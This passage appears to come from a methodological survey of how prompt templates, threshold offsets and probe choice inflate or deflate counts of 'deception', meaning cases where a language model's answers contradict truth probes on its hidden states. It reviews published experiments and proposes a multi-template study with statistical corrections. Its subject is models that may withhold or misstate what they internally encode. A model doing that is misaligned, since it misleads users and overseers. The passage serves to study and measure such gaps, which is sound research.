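In the example so far, the probe works equally well under both templates, as a retrained probe might, but a frozen probe can get worse. Suppose that under the new template it is confidently right on 30% of the items, unsure on 50% and confidently wrong on 20%. If its scores also follow bell curves, its AUC falls from about 0.96 to 0.59. The AUC of the frozen probe that Zolfaghari tested on reworded questions fell about as low, though perhaps for other reasons. The table shows the share of items in each category.

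| | No shift, good probe | Shift of 3, good probe | No shift, weak probe | Shift of 3, weak probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Deception" | 1.8% | 33.7% | 0.7% | 12.6% |
| Confabulation by the model | 0.3% | 6.3% | 1.1% | 21.0% |
| Heterogeneity | 48.2% | 16.3% | 49.3% | 37.4% |
| Confabulation by the probe | 2.4% | 0.4% | 9.5% | 1.6% |
| Agreement | 47.3% | 43.3% | 39.3% | 27.4% |

With the shifted query, switching to the weaker probe cuts "deception" by almost two thirds and more than triples confabulation, even though the query's answers stay the same. Confabulation suggests that the model had no good grounds for its answer, but here the probe fails to detect those grounds. A count dominated by confabulation is therefore reassuring only if the probe works well under the template used.

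A template can also shift a frozen probe's scores without changing how the probe ranks the items. Suppose it raises the scores so far that the probe confidently rates every item as true. The probe is then wrong about every false item, and the query is usually wrong about them too. The grid counts 92% of the items as agreement and almost none as "deception". If the template instead lowers the scores until the probe rates every item as false, "deception" rises to 42%. In both cases, the probe and the query rank the items as well as before.

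### Could an offset explain CREAK?

Liu and colleagues found a substantial number of "deception" cases only on CREAK, the collection of claims about people, places and things. The probe also made many errors there. Queries were least accurate on this dataset, at 51.1% for GPT2-XL and 50.4% for GPT-J. On science questions, GPT-J's queries were 84.1% accurate and fairly well calibrated, and query and probe rarely contradicted each other confidently.

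This combination resembles the last row of the first table, where accuracy is 51% and a third of the items count as "deception". Perhaps each model favoured the same answer, "true" or "false", on most of the CREAK claims, while its margins still ranked the claims fairly well. Testing this explanation requires the AUC of the margins or the share of "true" answers, and Liu and colleagues report neither.

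Results from similar models give some reason to doubt it. Correcting for a favoured answer barely helped GPT-J in the experiments of Burns and colleagues, or OPT-6.7b in those of Azaria and Mitchell. Querying these models did not reliably rank true statements above false ones, so moving the threshold could not help much. If the same was true on CREAK, the probe found information that the answer words did not reflect under that template. A different template might still have brought that information out, but it would have had to do more than shift the margins.

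### Agreement rate and KL divergence

More recent studies measure the gap without Liu and colleagues' categories. Park, Pyun and Jo (2026), in *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, trained a linear probe to pick the right option from the hidden state at the end of the prompt. They then compared it with the model's own choice in two ways. The agreement rate is the share of questions on which both favour the same option. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole distributions over the options:

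KL = Σ *p*_model(*a*) · ln(*p*_model(*a*) / *p*_probe(*a*)).

The KL divergence is 0 if the model and the probe give every option the same probability, and it grows when the model gives high probability to options that have low probability under the probe. If the model gives *yes* a probability of 0.95 on a yes-or-no question and the probe gives it 0.60, they agree on the answer, but the divergence is 0.33. If the model gives *yes* 0.55 and the probe gives it 0.45, they disagree, but the divergence is only 0.02. The KL divergence therefore depends mainly on differences in confidence, which the agreement rate ignores.

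The table gives some results for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. GSM8K consists of school maths problems, here with four options each. BBQ-Age tests for age prejudice. For about half of the BBQ questions, the correct option is that the answer is undetermined.

| Benchmark | Model | Accuracy of the answers | Gain with the probe, in points | Agreement rate | KL divergence |
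|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Qwen | 58.8% | 21.3 | 61.8% | 1.01 |
| | Llama | 56.7% | 19.6 | 62.1% | 0.63 |
| BBQ-Age | Qwen | 83.2% | 9.3 | 84.0% | 0.68 |
| | Llama | 59.9% | 29.3 | 59.2% | 0.59 |
| GSM8K | Qwen | 47.8% | 2.5 | 60.3% | 0.86 |
| | Llama | 32.6% | 4.1 | 53.7% | 0.35 |
| MMLU, science subjects | Qwen | 65.2% | 0.2 | 89.7% | 0.70 |
| | Llama | 54.7% | 0.2 | 91.1% | 0.32 |
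| ARC-Challenge | Qwen | 90.9% | 0.0 | 98.5% | 0.55 |
| | Llama | 85.0% | 0.2 | 98.0% | 0.43 |

A low agreement rate does not by itself show that a model fails to use what it knows, although Park and colleagues treat it as a sign of this. Qwen and its probe disagreed on just under 40% of the questions in both TruthfulQA and GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, the probe was right and Qwen was wrong on at least 21% of the questions. On GSM8K, the probe was right only half the time, and the cases where it was right and Qwen was wrong barely outnumbered the reverse, so the disagreement there is not evidence of unused knowledge.

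The KL divergence is even harder to interpret. For Llama it was almost the same on GSM8K and the science subjects of MMLU (0.35 and 0.32), although the agreement rates were 54% and 91%. Neither measure uses the right answer, so neither can distinguish "deception" from a confident mistake by the probe. Both also depend on the template. In the constructed example, a shift of 3 would lower the agreement rate from 77% to 51% if the good probe's scores also followed bell curves.

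### What the query format adds on the same benchmarks

Park and colleagues also posed some of the questions without options and had another model judge the free-text answers. Qwen's accuracy on GSM8K was 91.6% with free text, compared with 47.8% when it had to pick an option. The probe had recovered only 2.5 of those 44 points, so most of what the multiple-choice answers lacked was evidently not in the hidden state in a form that a linear probe could use. Most likely, the model had not yet worked out the answer, and writing free text let it do so. In that case, neither a faulty readout nor hidden knowledge describes the gap well.

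No format is best for every dataset. On BBQ-Age, free text brought Qwen to 89.7%, close to the probe's 92.5%. The two formats pose slightly different tasks, though, because the multiple-choice options show that an answer can be undetermined. On TruthfulQA, free text did worse than multiple choice, at 41.7%, probably because recognising the truth among four options is easier than stating it unaided.

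The Llama results on the two BBQ sets, about age and religion, look like a bias against the answer "undetermined". The model chose it in 13% to 27% of cases, while the probes chose it in 38% to 51%. A probe trained on labelled BBQ questions can learn that this option is right about half the time, but the model had no such examples. Making "undetermined" more likely for every question might recover part of the 29 points, but Park and colleagues did not try this.

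Some of their other findings are harder to explain as a simple preference for certain labels. They changed the hidden state just enough to make the direction that predicts the model's choice match the probe's output. Doing this at six layers raised Llama's accuracy on TruthfulQA from 56.7% to 73.5%, close to the probe's 76.3%. A shift in favour of one label would not transfer to a dataset with different labels, but directions learned on TruthfulQA, where options are numbered 1 to 4, also increased agreement by 5.7 points on BBQ-Age, where the three options have letters.

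The intervention shows that later layers respond to these directions. It is weaker evidence that the model already held the right answer, because the method writes a probe's prediction into the hidden state, and that probe was trained on right answers.

### Large gaps on misconceptions, small ones elsewhere

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with different models and measures in *The Confidence Manifold*. They reduced the hidden states to a few dimensions, averaged those of right answers and those of wrong answers separately, and classified each new answer by which average was closer. In Qwen2-7B, this method had an AUC of 0.91 to 0.97 on three ordinary question sets. Asking the model whether an answer is correct, a method called P(True), had an AUC of 0.93 to 0.95 on the same sets. On TruthfulQA, the AUC was 0.93 for the hidden states and only 0.48 for P(True).

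Since AUC ignores constant shifts, a threshold offset cannot explain that gap. Cho and colleagues attribute it to TruthfulQA's questions, which target misconceptions. A model may confidently endorse the false answer to such a question, and any score computed from its output will reflect that error. On this reading, the hidden states contain information about which answers are correct, but this information is missing from the output.

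The same paper also reports an AUC of 0.64 for P(True) on this model and dataset, which weakens the conclusion by reducing the gap from 0.45 to 0.30. P(True) is also only one way of asking. Kadavath and colleagues got good results with lettered options, which suggests that a low AUC under one template does not establish that the output lacks the information under all templates.

Across eight models, probes trained only on TruthfulQA had average AUCs of 0.39 to 0.66 on the ordinary question sets. They may have learned to distinguish right answers from popular errors in TruthfulQA rather than truth in general. Answer length does not explain their success on TruthfulQA, since a probe given only the length had an AUC of 0.54. In the instruction-tuned models, probes trained on several datasets together had average AUCs of 0.73 to 0.91 on a dataset left out of training, so at least part of the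 signal is more general. Cho and colleagues also added the probe's direction to Qwen2-7B's hidden states while it answered. The error rate ranged from 52% to 61% depending on the sign and strength, while random directions had almost no effect. The probe's direction therefore influences the answers, but far less than an AUC above 0.9 might suggest.

### Which claims of hidden knowledge would survive a better query?

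The strongest claims are about questions that a model repeatedly answers wrongly while a probe still picks the right answer. Orgad and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each question and used a probe to choose the one most likely to be correct. They compared the probe's choices with answers built from the model's most probable next tokens, random picks and majority votes. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the probe added little when the model was mostly right. When the model usually gave the same wrong answer but occasionally the right one, or varied between two answers, the probe raised accuracy by 30 to 40 points in some cases.

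A constant bias towards *yes* doesn't affect these comparisons, because the model writes out names and numbers. But all three rely on how often or how readily the model writes an answer. Showing the model the 30 candidates and asking which is correct could have closed some of the gap, but none of the comparisons did this.

Orgad and colleagues included P(True) and several scores based on token probabilities in a separate test of how well each method detects wrong answers. For each dataset, the table compares the probe with the best of the output scores they list. Winobias contains sentences in which gender stereotypes can mislead a model about whom a pronoun refers to.

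| Dataset | Mistral, best output score (AUC) | Mistral, probe | Llama 3, best output score (AUC) | Llama 3, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Maths problems | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Winobias | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.93 |

For Llama 3 on trivia and maths, most of the probe's advantage over guessing was already present in the output. The gap between probe and output is much larger on Winobias, and a different template might reduce it, but correcting a threshold would not. One P(True) template clearly worked poorly for Mistral on this dataset. Its AUC was 0.40, so wrong answers scored higher than right ones more often than not.

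Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, made the most careful attempt to define hidden knowledge. For each question they formed every pair of one right and one wrong answer. A scoring method's knowledge of the question, *K*, is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

*K* = (pairs with the right answer ahead) / (all pairs).

A model has hidden knowledge if some score computed from its internal states has a higher average *K* than every score computed from its output probabilities, by more than chance would explain. The experiment covered three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and used about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The candidate answers came from 1,000 sampled answers per question, plus the reference answer if the model had not produced it.

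An example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its code with a BMW engine. The table shows the scores in Gemma 2 9B.

| Candidate | Right? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
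| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| ***K*** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe's *K* was higher than that of any output score in all twelve combinations of model and topic, and on average 40% higher than that of the best output score. On 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a right answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 1%, yet the probe ranked the right answers above every wrong one.

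All candidates in this design answer the same question, so adding a constant to their margins cannot change which one scores higher. This rules out a constant shift, the explanation that works so well for Qwen3-0.6B. Villuri and colleagues object to probing generated answers because wrong ones are often visibly incomplete. That objection is weaker here because most candidates are short names of the right type.

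An offset could still matter indirectly. Four of the six P(True) scores in the example are above 0.92, and two candidates tie at 0.980. The tie earns no credit because *K* requires the correct answer to score strictly higher. A template that kept scores away from the top of the scale might separate the two candidates, though possibly in the wrong order.

The choice of query already makes a large difference in these results. P(True) beat the probability of writing an answer in every combination, and the probe's advantage over P(True) was 14% in Llama and 57% in Gemma. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording of each question, although their definition averages over all paraphrases. They also did not optimise the instruction that asks the model to answer, and they note that a carefully worded one could do significantly better.

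A claim of this kind can never be final, because the definition compares the probe with every possible output score, and a new template could produce a score good enough to remove the gap. The 14% gap in Llama looks vulnerable to this. The 57% gap in Gemma is more likely to survive, at least in part, because a template would have to reorder many candidates within the same question to close it. Part of the Gemma gap may also reflect training, since the probe was trained on 2,000 labelled questions on the same four topics and the output scores were not.

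The example also shows that "perfect" knowledge in this sense differs from confidence. The probe gives "Volvo", the correct answer, a probability of 0.08, so it is confidently wrong about that answer taken alone. Hidden knowledge therefore need not count as "deception" in Liu and colleagues' grid.

Villuri and colleagues' results support the opposing view that most of the gap is a fault in the readout. On their logic task, the probe's AUC was only a little higher than the margin's, and in the two larger models the 95% confidence intervals for the difference begin at almost exactly zero. The premises in that task contain everything needed for the answer, whereas Gekhman and colleagues studied obscure facts that the model had to recall. Both readings can be correct for their own task, and neither result shows which one applies to a new dataset.

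### When the form of the exchange changes

Two papers from October 2026 report experiments that change more than the wording of a prompt. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much hidden states improve error detection beyond what a researcher can learn without them. They first combined five other sources of information: the identity of the answer, its visible form, its text, token probabilities together with repeated samples, and the prompt. They then added a probe and recorded the gain in AUC.

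In one task, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B wrote the catalogue number of a known security weakness or attack technique from its description. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity.

| | Gain in AUC from hidden states, open recall | Gain in AUC from hidden states, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0016 | 0.0289 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.0040 | 0.0596 |

Hidden states alone detected errors better in open recall than in multiple choice, but they added less in open recall because the output already revealed the errors. For Qwen, the catalogue numbers alone predicted errors with an AUC of 0.98. In multiple choice, a single letter shows much less about how the model arrived at it, so a probe can add more. When Li and colleagues gave the comparison method the model's full response as well as the chosen option, Llama's gain from hidden states in multiple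 choice fell from 0.060 to 0.039.

However, the two tasks differ in more than format. In open recall, an answer counted as wrong only if the number did not exist in the catalogue, so a real number for the wrong weakness counted as correct. The comparison shows that a high AUC is a poor guide to how much a probe adds, but it cannot show how much of the tenfold difference comes from the format.

Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, kept the question the same and added a second user message. In it, the user asked for the answer again, agreed with the first answer, or called it wrong and supplied another. Tran trained a probe to predict whether first answers were correct, froze it, and applied it to the second answers.

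In Qwen2.5-7B, 81 trivia answers were wrong both before and after the user repeated the question. The frozen probe rated the second answer as more likely to be correct on 79 of the 80 distinct questions involved. Such a rise can move an item to a different cell of the grid even when the answer stays the same. For example, if the model is confident in a wrong answer and the probe gives it a 25% chance of being right, the item counts as "deception". If the probe's estimate rises to 50% after the repeated question, the same error counts as confabulation.

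Tran concludes that this probe follows the answer a model sticks to, not the truth. On questions left out of the probe's training, the pattern held up in Qwen2.5-7B and had some support in Llama-3-8B, but it did not hold up in four other models. The probe was also trained on first turns, so part of the rise may come from the second turn's new format shifting the probe's scores.

The same 81 errors were used to test whether a different exchange brings out a hidden answer. Asking again up to the fifth turn corrected two of them, and starting a new chat corrected none. Offering the option to abstain also corrected none, but the model abstained on 94% of the persistent errors and 62% of the answers that had stayed correct, so its abstentions gave some information about which answers were doubtful. When the user stated the right answer, the model adopted it in 75% to 95% of cases, but models also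 adopted plausible wrong answers.

If the model had known many of these answers and failed to give them only because of how the question was phrased, asking again or in a new chat should have produced more than two of them. But neither attempt asked the model to judge a proposed answer, the kind of query whose results came closest to the probe's in the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues.

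## How to measure disagreements across many prompts

To find out how much of a "deception" count comes from the template, a researcher needs query and probe results for the same questions under many templates. Villuri and colleagues came close to this design by querying five models under 24 templates each, but they did not report probe results for the individual templates. Published work also covers most of the other parts of a fuller study. The exceptions are two proposed steps, which are to sort the disagreements again after correcting the query's threshold and to compare them with the disagreements between two probes.

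### Choosing templates and questions

The researcher first has to decide which templates the result should apply to. An average over twelve particular templates describes only those twelve, so a claim about reasonable prompts in general needs templates drawn at random from a population that the researcher has described. *New Report*, a February 2026 overview from the US standards agency NIST, similarly distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's fixed questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, which is harder to estimate precisely.

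One way to describe a population of prompts is to list interchangeable parts and combine them, as FormatSpread's grammar does. *The Unsampled Truth* (2026) combines four prompt components, each with five versions, to produce 625 prompts for a single personality questionnaire item. For yes-or-no questions, four phrasings, five separators, three pairs of answer words and two option orders would give 120 templates, and a random 24 could serve as the sample.

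All templates must ask the same thing, because one faulty template can dominate the results. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, tested models on MMLU with four prompts, and accuracy was between 83.9% and 85.3%. A fifth prompt lacked the instruction to answer with a letter, so many responses were cut off at the length limit. Wording accounted for 2.7% of the variance of the estimated accuracy without this prompt, and 70% when it was included and the truncated responses were counted as wrong.

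Some checks can catch such prompts in advance. Sadrieh read every template and removed those that no model could reasonably solve. One removed template asked what the question "Where is the Eiffel Tower?" asks for and expected the answer "other location". Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, had a language model check 100 altered questions for each combination of benchmark and alteration. For the riskiest changes, such as typos and deleted words, three experts also checked samples of 35. Overall, 99.8% of the checked questions kept all the information needed to answer them.

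Messing also requires the same answer format in every prompt. But a study of disagreements varies the answer words too, so it is better to treat them as a separate factor and report the results for each pair of words. Otherwise, a few templates with arbitrary letters might distort the average, since such letters could reverse the margins in Villuri and colleagues' experiments.

The questions need exact labels and roughly equal numbers of *yes* and *no* answers. About 1,000 questions could be used for testing, and a separate set for training the probes and fitting thresholds.

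### Recording the queries and probes

The researcher then puts every test question into every template, so that any two templates can be compared on the same questions. One pass through the model yields both the margin and the hidden states. The sign of the margin gives the forced choice between two single-token answers, so this readout needs no extra work. Free text takes longer, so the researcher may have to limit it to a random 200 questions per template. Villuri and colleagues used all three readouts, but they searched the free text for the words YES and NO. Having a second model judge the text, as Hua and colleagues did, would recognise more answers.

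Each template also needs readings from three probes:

- a probe retrained under that template
- a frozen probe from one reference template
- a probe trained on a mixture of twelve templates and tested on the other twelve, to test whether one set of weights works under unfamiliar templates.

Jayabahu's experiments included all three kinds of probe. The probes should be trained on the same number of examples, because extra data would give the mixed probe an unfair advantage.

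The choice of layer must not depend on the test questions. In Villuri and colleagues' experiments, this precaution changed the AUC by at most 0.001. The choice could matter more here, since Poulis and colleagues found that truth can become readable at a later layer under another template. The retrained probe should therefore be read at both the reference template's layer and the best layer for its own template.

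### Separating a moved threshold from other changes

For every question and template, the researcher saves the query's probability for the right answer and the probe's. The joint distribution of these two numbers is enough to fill Liu and colleagues' grid with any cut-offs. The researcher then fits one threshold per template on the training questions, subtracts it from all the margins, and fills the grid again. In Qwen3-0.6B, Villuri and colleagues' fitted threshold stayed within about 0.02 of 2.93 when they left out different logical structures, so a researcher can estimate the threshold well within one template.

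The table shows the share of "deception" under four invented templates. It continues the constructed example from the previous section, in which the margins of true and false items follow bell curves centred on +1 and −1.

| Effect of the template | AUC of the margin | Frozen probe, original threshold | Frozen probe, fitted threshold | Retrained probe, fitted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
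| Adds 1 to every margin | 0.92 | 6.4% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Moves the centres to +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.71 | 6.5% | 6.5% | 6.5% |
| Makes the frozen probe less accurate | 0.92 | 0.7% | 0.7% | 1.8% |

A change in prompt format can shift the threshold between a model's yes and no answers, or it can make the model worse at ranking true statements above false ones. Both produce almost the same number of disagreements with the probe, which get counted as "deception". Refitting the threshold removes the excess disagreements if the threshold shifted, but has no effect if the ranking got worse. The count can also change when the model's answers haven't, because the frozen probe fits the new format badly. In that case, retraining the probe restores the original count.

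One threshold doesn't correct for scale, so it can't undo the extra "deception" from a template that doubles every margin. The researcher can correct for scale by also fitting a slope, which means dividing all the margins by a second number chosen to make the confidences match the accuracy. Villuri and colleagues fitted both numbers and got no better accuracy than with the threshold alone, as one would expect, since a slope changes the confidence but not the answers. The slope could matter a good deal for a grid based on confidence.

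The frozen probe may need its own threshold, because a template can shift its scores too. A real template may also have several of these effects at once, so it is safest to report the grid with and without each correction instead of assigning every template to a single cause.

### Varying the cut-offs

The comparison between templates also depends on the cut-off for counting an answer as confident. With the cut-off at ⅔, the query is confidently wrong on 4.5% of items under the constructed example's original template and 45% under a template that adds 3 to every margin, a ratio of 10. With the cut-off at 0.9, the shares are 0.07% and 21%, a ratio of about 300. Plotting the count against cut-offs from 0.6 to 0.95 would show both results.

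Another option is to count the most confident third of each method's answers as confident, whatever their probabilities. This avoids assuming that a probability of 0.8 means the same thing for a query and a probe. However, it gives every template the same number of confident answers, so it would hide a real change in overall confidence. For this reason, it is best to use both approaches together.

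### Comparing two probes

Two probes that use the same hidden states will still disagree on some questions because each is trained on a limited sample. The researcher can measure this by training two probes on different random samples of the training questions and counting how often one is confidently right on a question where the other is confidently wrong. Averaging this count over 20 pairs of samples gives a stable estimate.

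Suppose 60 of 1,000 questions count as "deception" because the model's answer disagrees with a truth probe, and two probes trained on different samples of the data disagree in the same way on 40. The disagreement between the probes isn't deception, so a count of 60 would be weak evidence that the model is hiding anything. If the two probes disagreed in this way on only 5 questions, sampling of the training data could not explain most of the 60.

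Disagreement between two probes is probably too low a baseline, because two probes of the same type at the same layer tend to make the same mistakes, while a query and a probe differ in many harmless ways. The number of confident contradictions between two queries asked under different templates would be a useful second baseline. It includes the effects of wording, which the first baseline misses because both probes share the same wording.

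### How many questions and templates

If 5% of 1,000 questions fall into the "deception" cell under one template, the standard error is √(0.05 × 0.95 / 1,000), or 0.7 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3.6% to 6.4%. This interval reflects only the uncertainty from sampling questions, not from choosing a template. If the results of 12 templates have a standard deviation of 10 points, their mean has a standard error of 10/√12, or 2.9 points, and adding more questions won't reduce it.

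Messing gives a planning formula that includes both sources of error. For one model and one run, it reduces to

SE² = σ²(item)/*N* + σ²(template)/*T* + σ²(interaction)/(*NT*),

where *N* is the number of questions, *T* the number of templates, and each σ² a variance estimated from a small pilot study. The next table assumes that 20% of the items count as "deception" on average. The variances are 600 for items, 100 for templates and 900 for the interaction, in squared percentage points.

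| Questions | Templates | Combinations to test | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 10.1 |
| 1,000 | 12 | 12,000 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 12 | 120,000 | 2.9 |
| 240 | 50 | 12,000 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 120 | 12,000 | 2.6 |

Using ten times as many questions barely reduces the standard error, while spreading the same 12,000 tests over more templates cuts it by almost a third. The usual formula for a single template would give a standard error of 1.3 points in the first row, about an eighth of the correct figure.

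In Messing's simulation with pairs of chatbot answers, confidence intervals based on one judge and one prompt became less reliable as the number of pairs grew. Three language models served as judges and scored each pair under five prompts, and the average of all their scores served as the true value. With 100 pairs, the intervals contained the true value about as often as they should. With 2,000 pairs, 95% intervals contained it only 78% of the time, because the extra data narrowed each interval around the result of one particular judge and prompt.

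The estimated standard deviation across templates is uncertain. If the estimate is 10 points and the results follow a bell curve, the 95% interval runs from 5.7 to 37 points with four templates, from 7.1 to 17 with twelve, and from 7.8 to 14 with 24. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the same problem with simulated ratings and recommends six to ten carefully checked wordings. That may be enough to estimate an average, but it gives only a rough estimate of the spread. On ARC-Challenge, however, Hua and colleagues report that their twelve templates gave nearly the same variance as more than 100.

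### Comparing two templates

For two particular templates, the researcher can use the fact that both contain the same questions. Suppose 50 of 1,000 questions count as "deception" under template A and 80 under template B, with 20 in both groups. Then 30 questions count only under A and 60 only under B. McNemar's test uses just these changed questions:

χ² = (60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 10.

If the template made no difference, a value at least this large would occur about 0.16% of the time. The net change is 30 questions, but 90 moved in or out of the cell. The researcher should report both numbers.

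Twelve templates form 66 pairs, so some will differ by chance. The simplest correction divides the usual 5% limit by 66. A pair then needs a χ² of about 11.3, so the value of 10 would no longer be enough. McNemar's test also covers only the two templates in a pair.

Picking the most striking template after seeing the results adds its own bias. Messing estimates this bias by multiplying the standard deviation across templates by the expected maximum of a set of standard normal draws, one per template. For twelve templates, the expected maximum is about 1.63, so with a standard deviation of 10 points, reporting only the template with the most "deception" would overstate the average by about 16 points.

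Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, propose a method called SIREN for cases where the goal is to select a prompt, such as when tuning one. It repeatedly splits fresh questions into two parts, using one to decide how much weight each shortlisted prompt gets and the other to measure the result. This removes the advantage a prompt gets from being selected on questions that happened to favor it. It doesn't make the selected template typical, so a study of disagreements should still report results for the whole sample of templates.

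### Resampling related questions together

The formulas so far treat questions as independent, but many datasets contain groups of similar ones. Villuri and colleagues' 1,200 items come from 30 logical structures, with 40 items each. If results within a structure have a correlation of only 0.05, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 39 × 0.05, or 2.95. The standard error of a 5% cell then rises from 0.6 to 1.1 percentage points.

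Villuri and colleagues allowed for this with a cluster bootstrap. They drew 30 structures at random with replacement, so some appeared several times and others not at all, and recalculated the result. They repeated this 2,000 times and used the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval. A comparison of two templates should use the same draw for both, as Sadrieh did by resampling the same questions for each pair of training methods. For a claim about templates in general, each repetition must also draw a new set of templates with replacement.

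This procedure keeps the probes fixed, so it leaves out the variation that comes from their training data. Comparing the pairs of probes trained on different samples gives a rough idea of how large that variation is.

### Dividing the variance

Variance decomposition estimates how much of the variation comes from questions, from templates and from particular combinations of the two. It splits each result into the overall average, the question's deviation from that average, the template's deviation from it, and a remainder that contains the interaction and any random noise. The estimates depend heavily on which quantity the researcher analyses, as in this invented example.

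| Question | Right answer | Margin, template 1 | Margin, template 2 | Correct, template 1 | Correct, template 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is Sting a musician? | yes | −1 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Is Sting English? | yes | −2 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Is Sting a police officer? | no | −4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Is Sting a chess grandmaster? | no | −5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Template 2 adds 6 to every margin. The template accounts for 78% of the variance in the margins, the question for 22%, and their interaction for none. In the correctness scores, each template and each question averages 50%, so the interaction accounts for all the variance. Scoring correctness therefore makes a simple threshold shift look like an effect specific to each question, as Sadrieh's range-based measure can.

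Romanou and colleagues use a simpler method, which splits the variance in correctness into the variance between questions and the average variance within a question across prompts. By this measure, prompts account for up to half the variance for some models. The within-question part mixes the template's effect, the interaction and random noise, and they call it an upper bound. In the example, this part would be 100% of the variance, and the split would not show that a single constant is responsible.

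A model of the margins can separate the two effects of interest:

*m* = *a*(template) + *b*(template) · *r* + *c*(question) + remainder,

where *r* is +½ if the right answer is *yes* and −½ if it is *no*. With balanced questions, *a* is the template's average margin, which sets the threshold offset. The slope *b* is the distance between the average margins of true and false items, which affects the ranking. In the example, *a* is −3 for one template and 3 for the other, while *b* is 3 for both. Messing and Kishore fit models of this general type with lme4, a free statistics package. The term for the right answer is a further proposal.

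One run per combination isn't enough to separate interaction from noise in the remainder. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) uses three runs for this reason. Margins need fewer repeats than sampled text because they involve no random choice of tokens. Small numerical differences can still occur between runs, so repeating at least a few hundred combinations is worthwhile.

### Estimating the results from partial data

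Testing every question under every template can be expensive, especially with free text. Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, introduced PromptEval, which tests a small share of the combinations and predicts the rest. Its simplest version assumes that

*P*(correct) = σ(θ − β),

where θ describes how well the template works and β how hard the question is. The procedure has three steps:

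1. Choose the combinations to test. PromptEval takes a template with the fewest tests so far and pairs it with a question that also has few, so that neither templates nor questions are left out.
2. Fit θ and β to the results by logistic regression. More elaborate versions predict θ from features of the template, such as colons and line breaks, or from a numerical summary of its text.
3. Estimate each template's accuracy from its observed results and the predictions for the untested questions. If a template got 15 of 20 questions right and the predicted average for the other 80 is 60%, the estimate is (15 + 48) / 100 = 63%.

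The aim is to estimate the distribution of accuracy across templates. On MMLU, Polo and colleagues did this for 100 templates with only as many tests as it would take to evaluate two to four templates in full. For a single subject or task, 200 tests, or about 1% of the template-question combinations, were often enough to estimate the median. Accuracy was harder to estimate for the best and worst templates, which determine the spread.

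The formula has no term for the interaction between template and item, which is a problem when templates favour an answer word. A bias towards *yes* makes true items easier and false items harder, while changing θ makes all items easier or harder together. One solution would be to predict whether the model answers *yes* instead of whether it is correct. Then θ would represent the template's tendency towards *yes*, and the formula could account for a threshold shift.

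Estimating how often rare disagreements occur takes more data than estimating accuracy. With 200 tests spread over 100 templates, a type of disagreement that occurs in 5% of tests would appear about ten times, so most templates would have no cases and their estimates would depend on PromptEval's formula. PromptEval also saves less computation when probes are retrained, because retraining requires hidden states for the training questions under every template. It may be most useful for free-text answers, with margins and probe outputs measured in full rather than estimated.

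*N$^2$* (2025) uses PromptEval's data from 15 models, 100 templates and 57 subjects to test a different approach, which estimates the distribution of scores for an untested model-subject pair from the most similar models and subjects. This could help a researcher who already has results for many models. It would be risky for a new model that responds to templates differently from the others, and Polo and colleagues found little consistency across models in which templates work best.

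### Controls

A probe can look accurate because the candidate sentence alone reveals the answer. Villuri and colleagues' probe had an AUC of 0.817 without the premises, and 0.828 when they replaced the premises with those of another argument. The baseline for the probe's result on complete arguments should therefore be about 0.82 rather than 0.5. Factual questions have no premises to remove, so the equivalent control is a classifier that uses only the words.

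Such baselines on surface features take little work to run. On the logic task, word overlap between the premises and the conclusion gave an AUC of 0.759, and a classifier on the output of a separate, general-purpose text encoder gave 0.642. For generated answers, the features should include length, format and completeness. The researcher should also count how many "deception" cases remain after removing the questions that the surface baseline classifies correctly with high confidence.

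Testing on held-out templates is a control for both methods. A mixed probe that works only under its twelve training templates may have learned twelve separate rules. A random split can put near-copies of a template in both the training and test sets, so holding out an entire phrasing or pair of answer words is a stricter test. Any threshold that a researcher recommends for general use needs the same test. Fitting a separate threshold for each template can reveal a shift, but it doesn't show that the correction would work under a new template.

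Researchers can run only the query half of the design on closed commercial models, because the providers don't release hidden states. Hua and colleagues could use probability scoring only for their four open models and judged the three commercial ones by their written answers. Where an interface returns token probabilities or accepts a logit bias, a researcher can still estimate the margins, their AUC and the threshold offset for each template. These measure how much format changes the answers, but not how many errors would count as "deception". A probe on an open model can't supply that count, because it reads the open model's hidden states, not those of the model that gave the answers.
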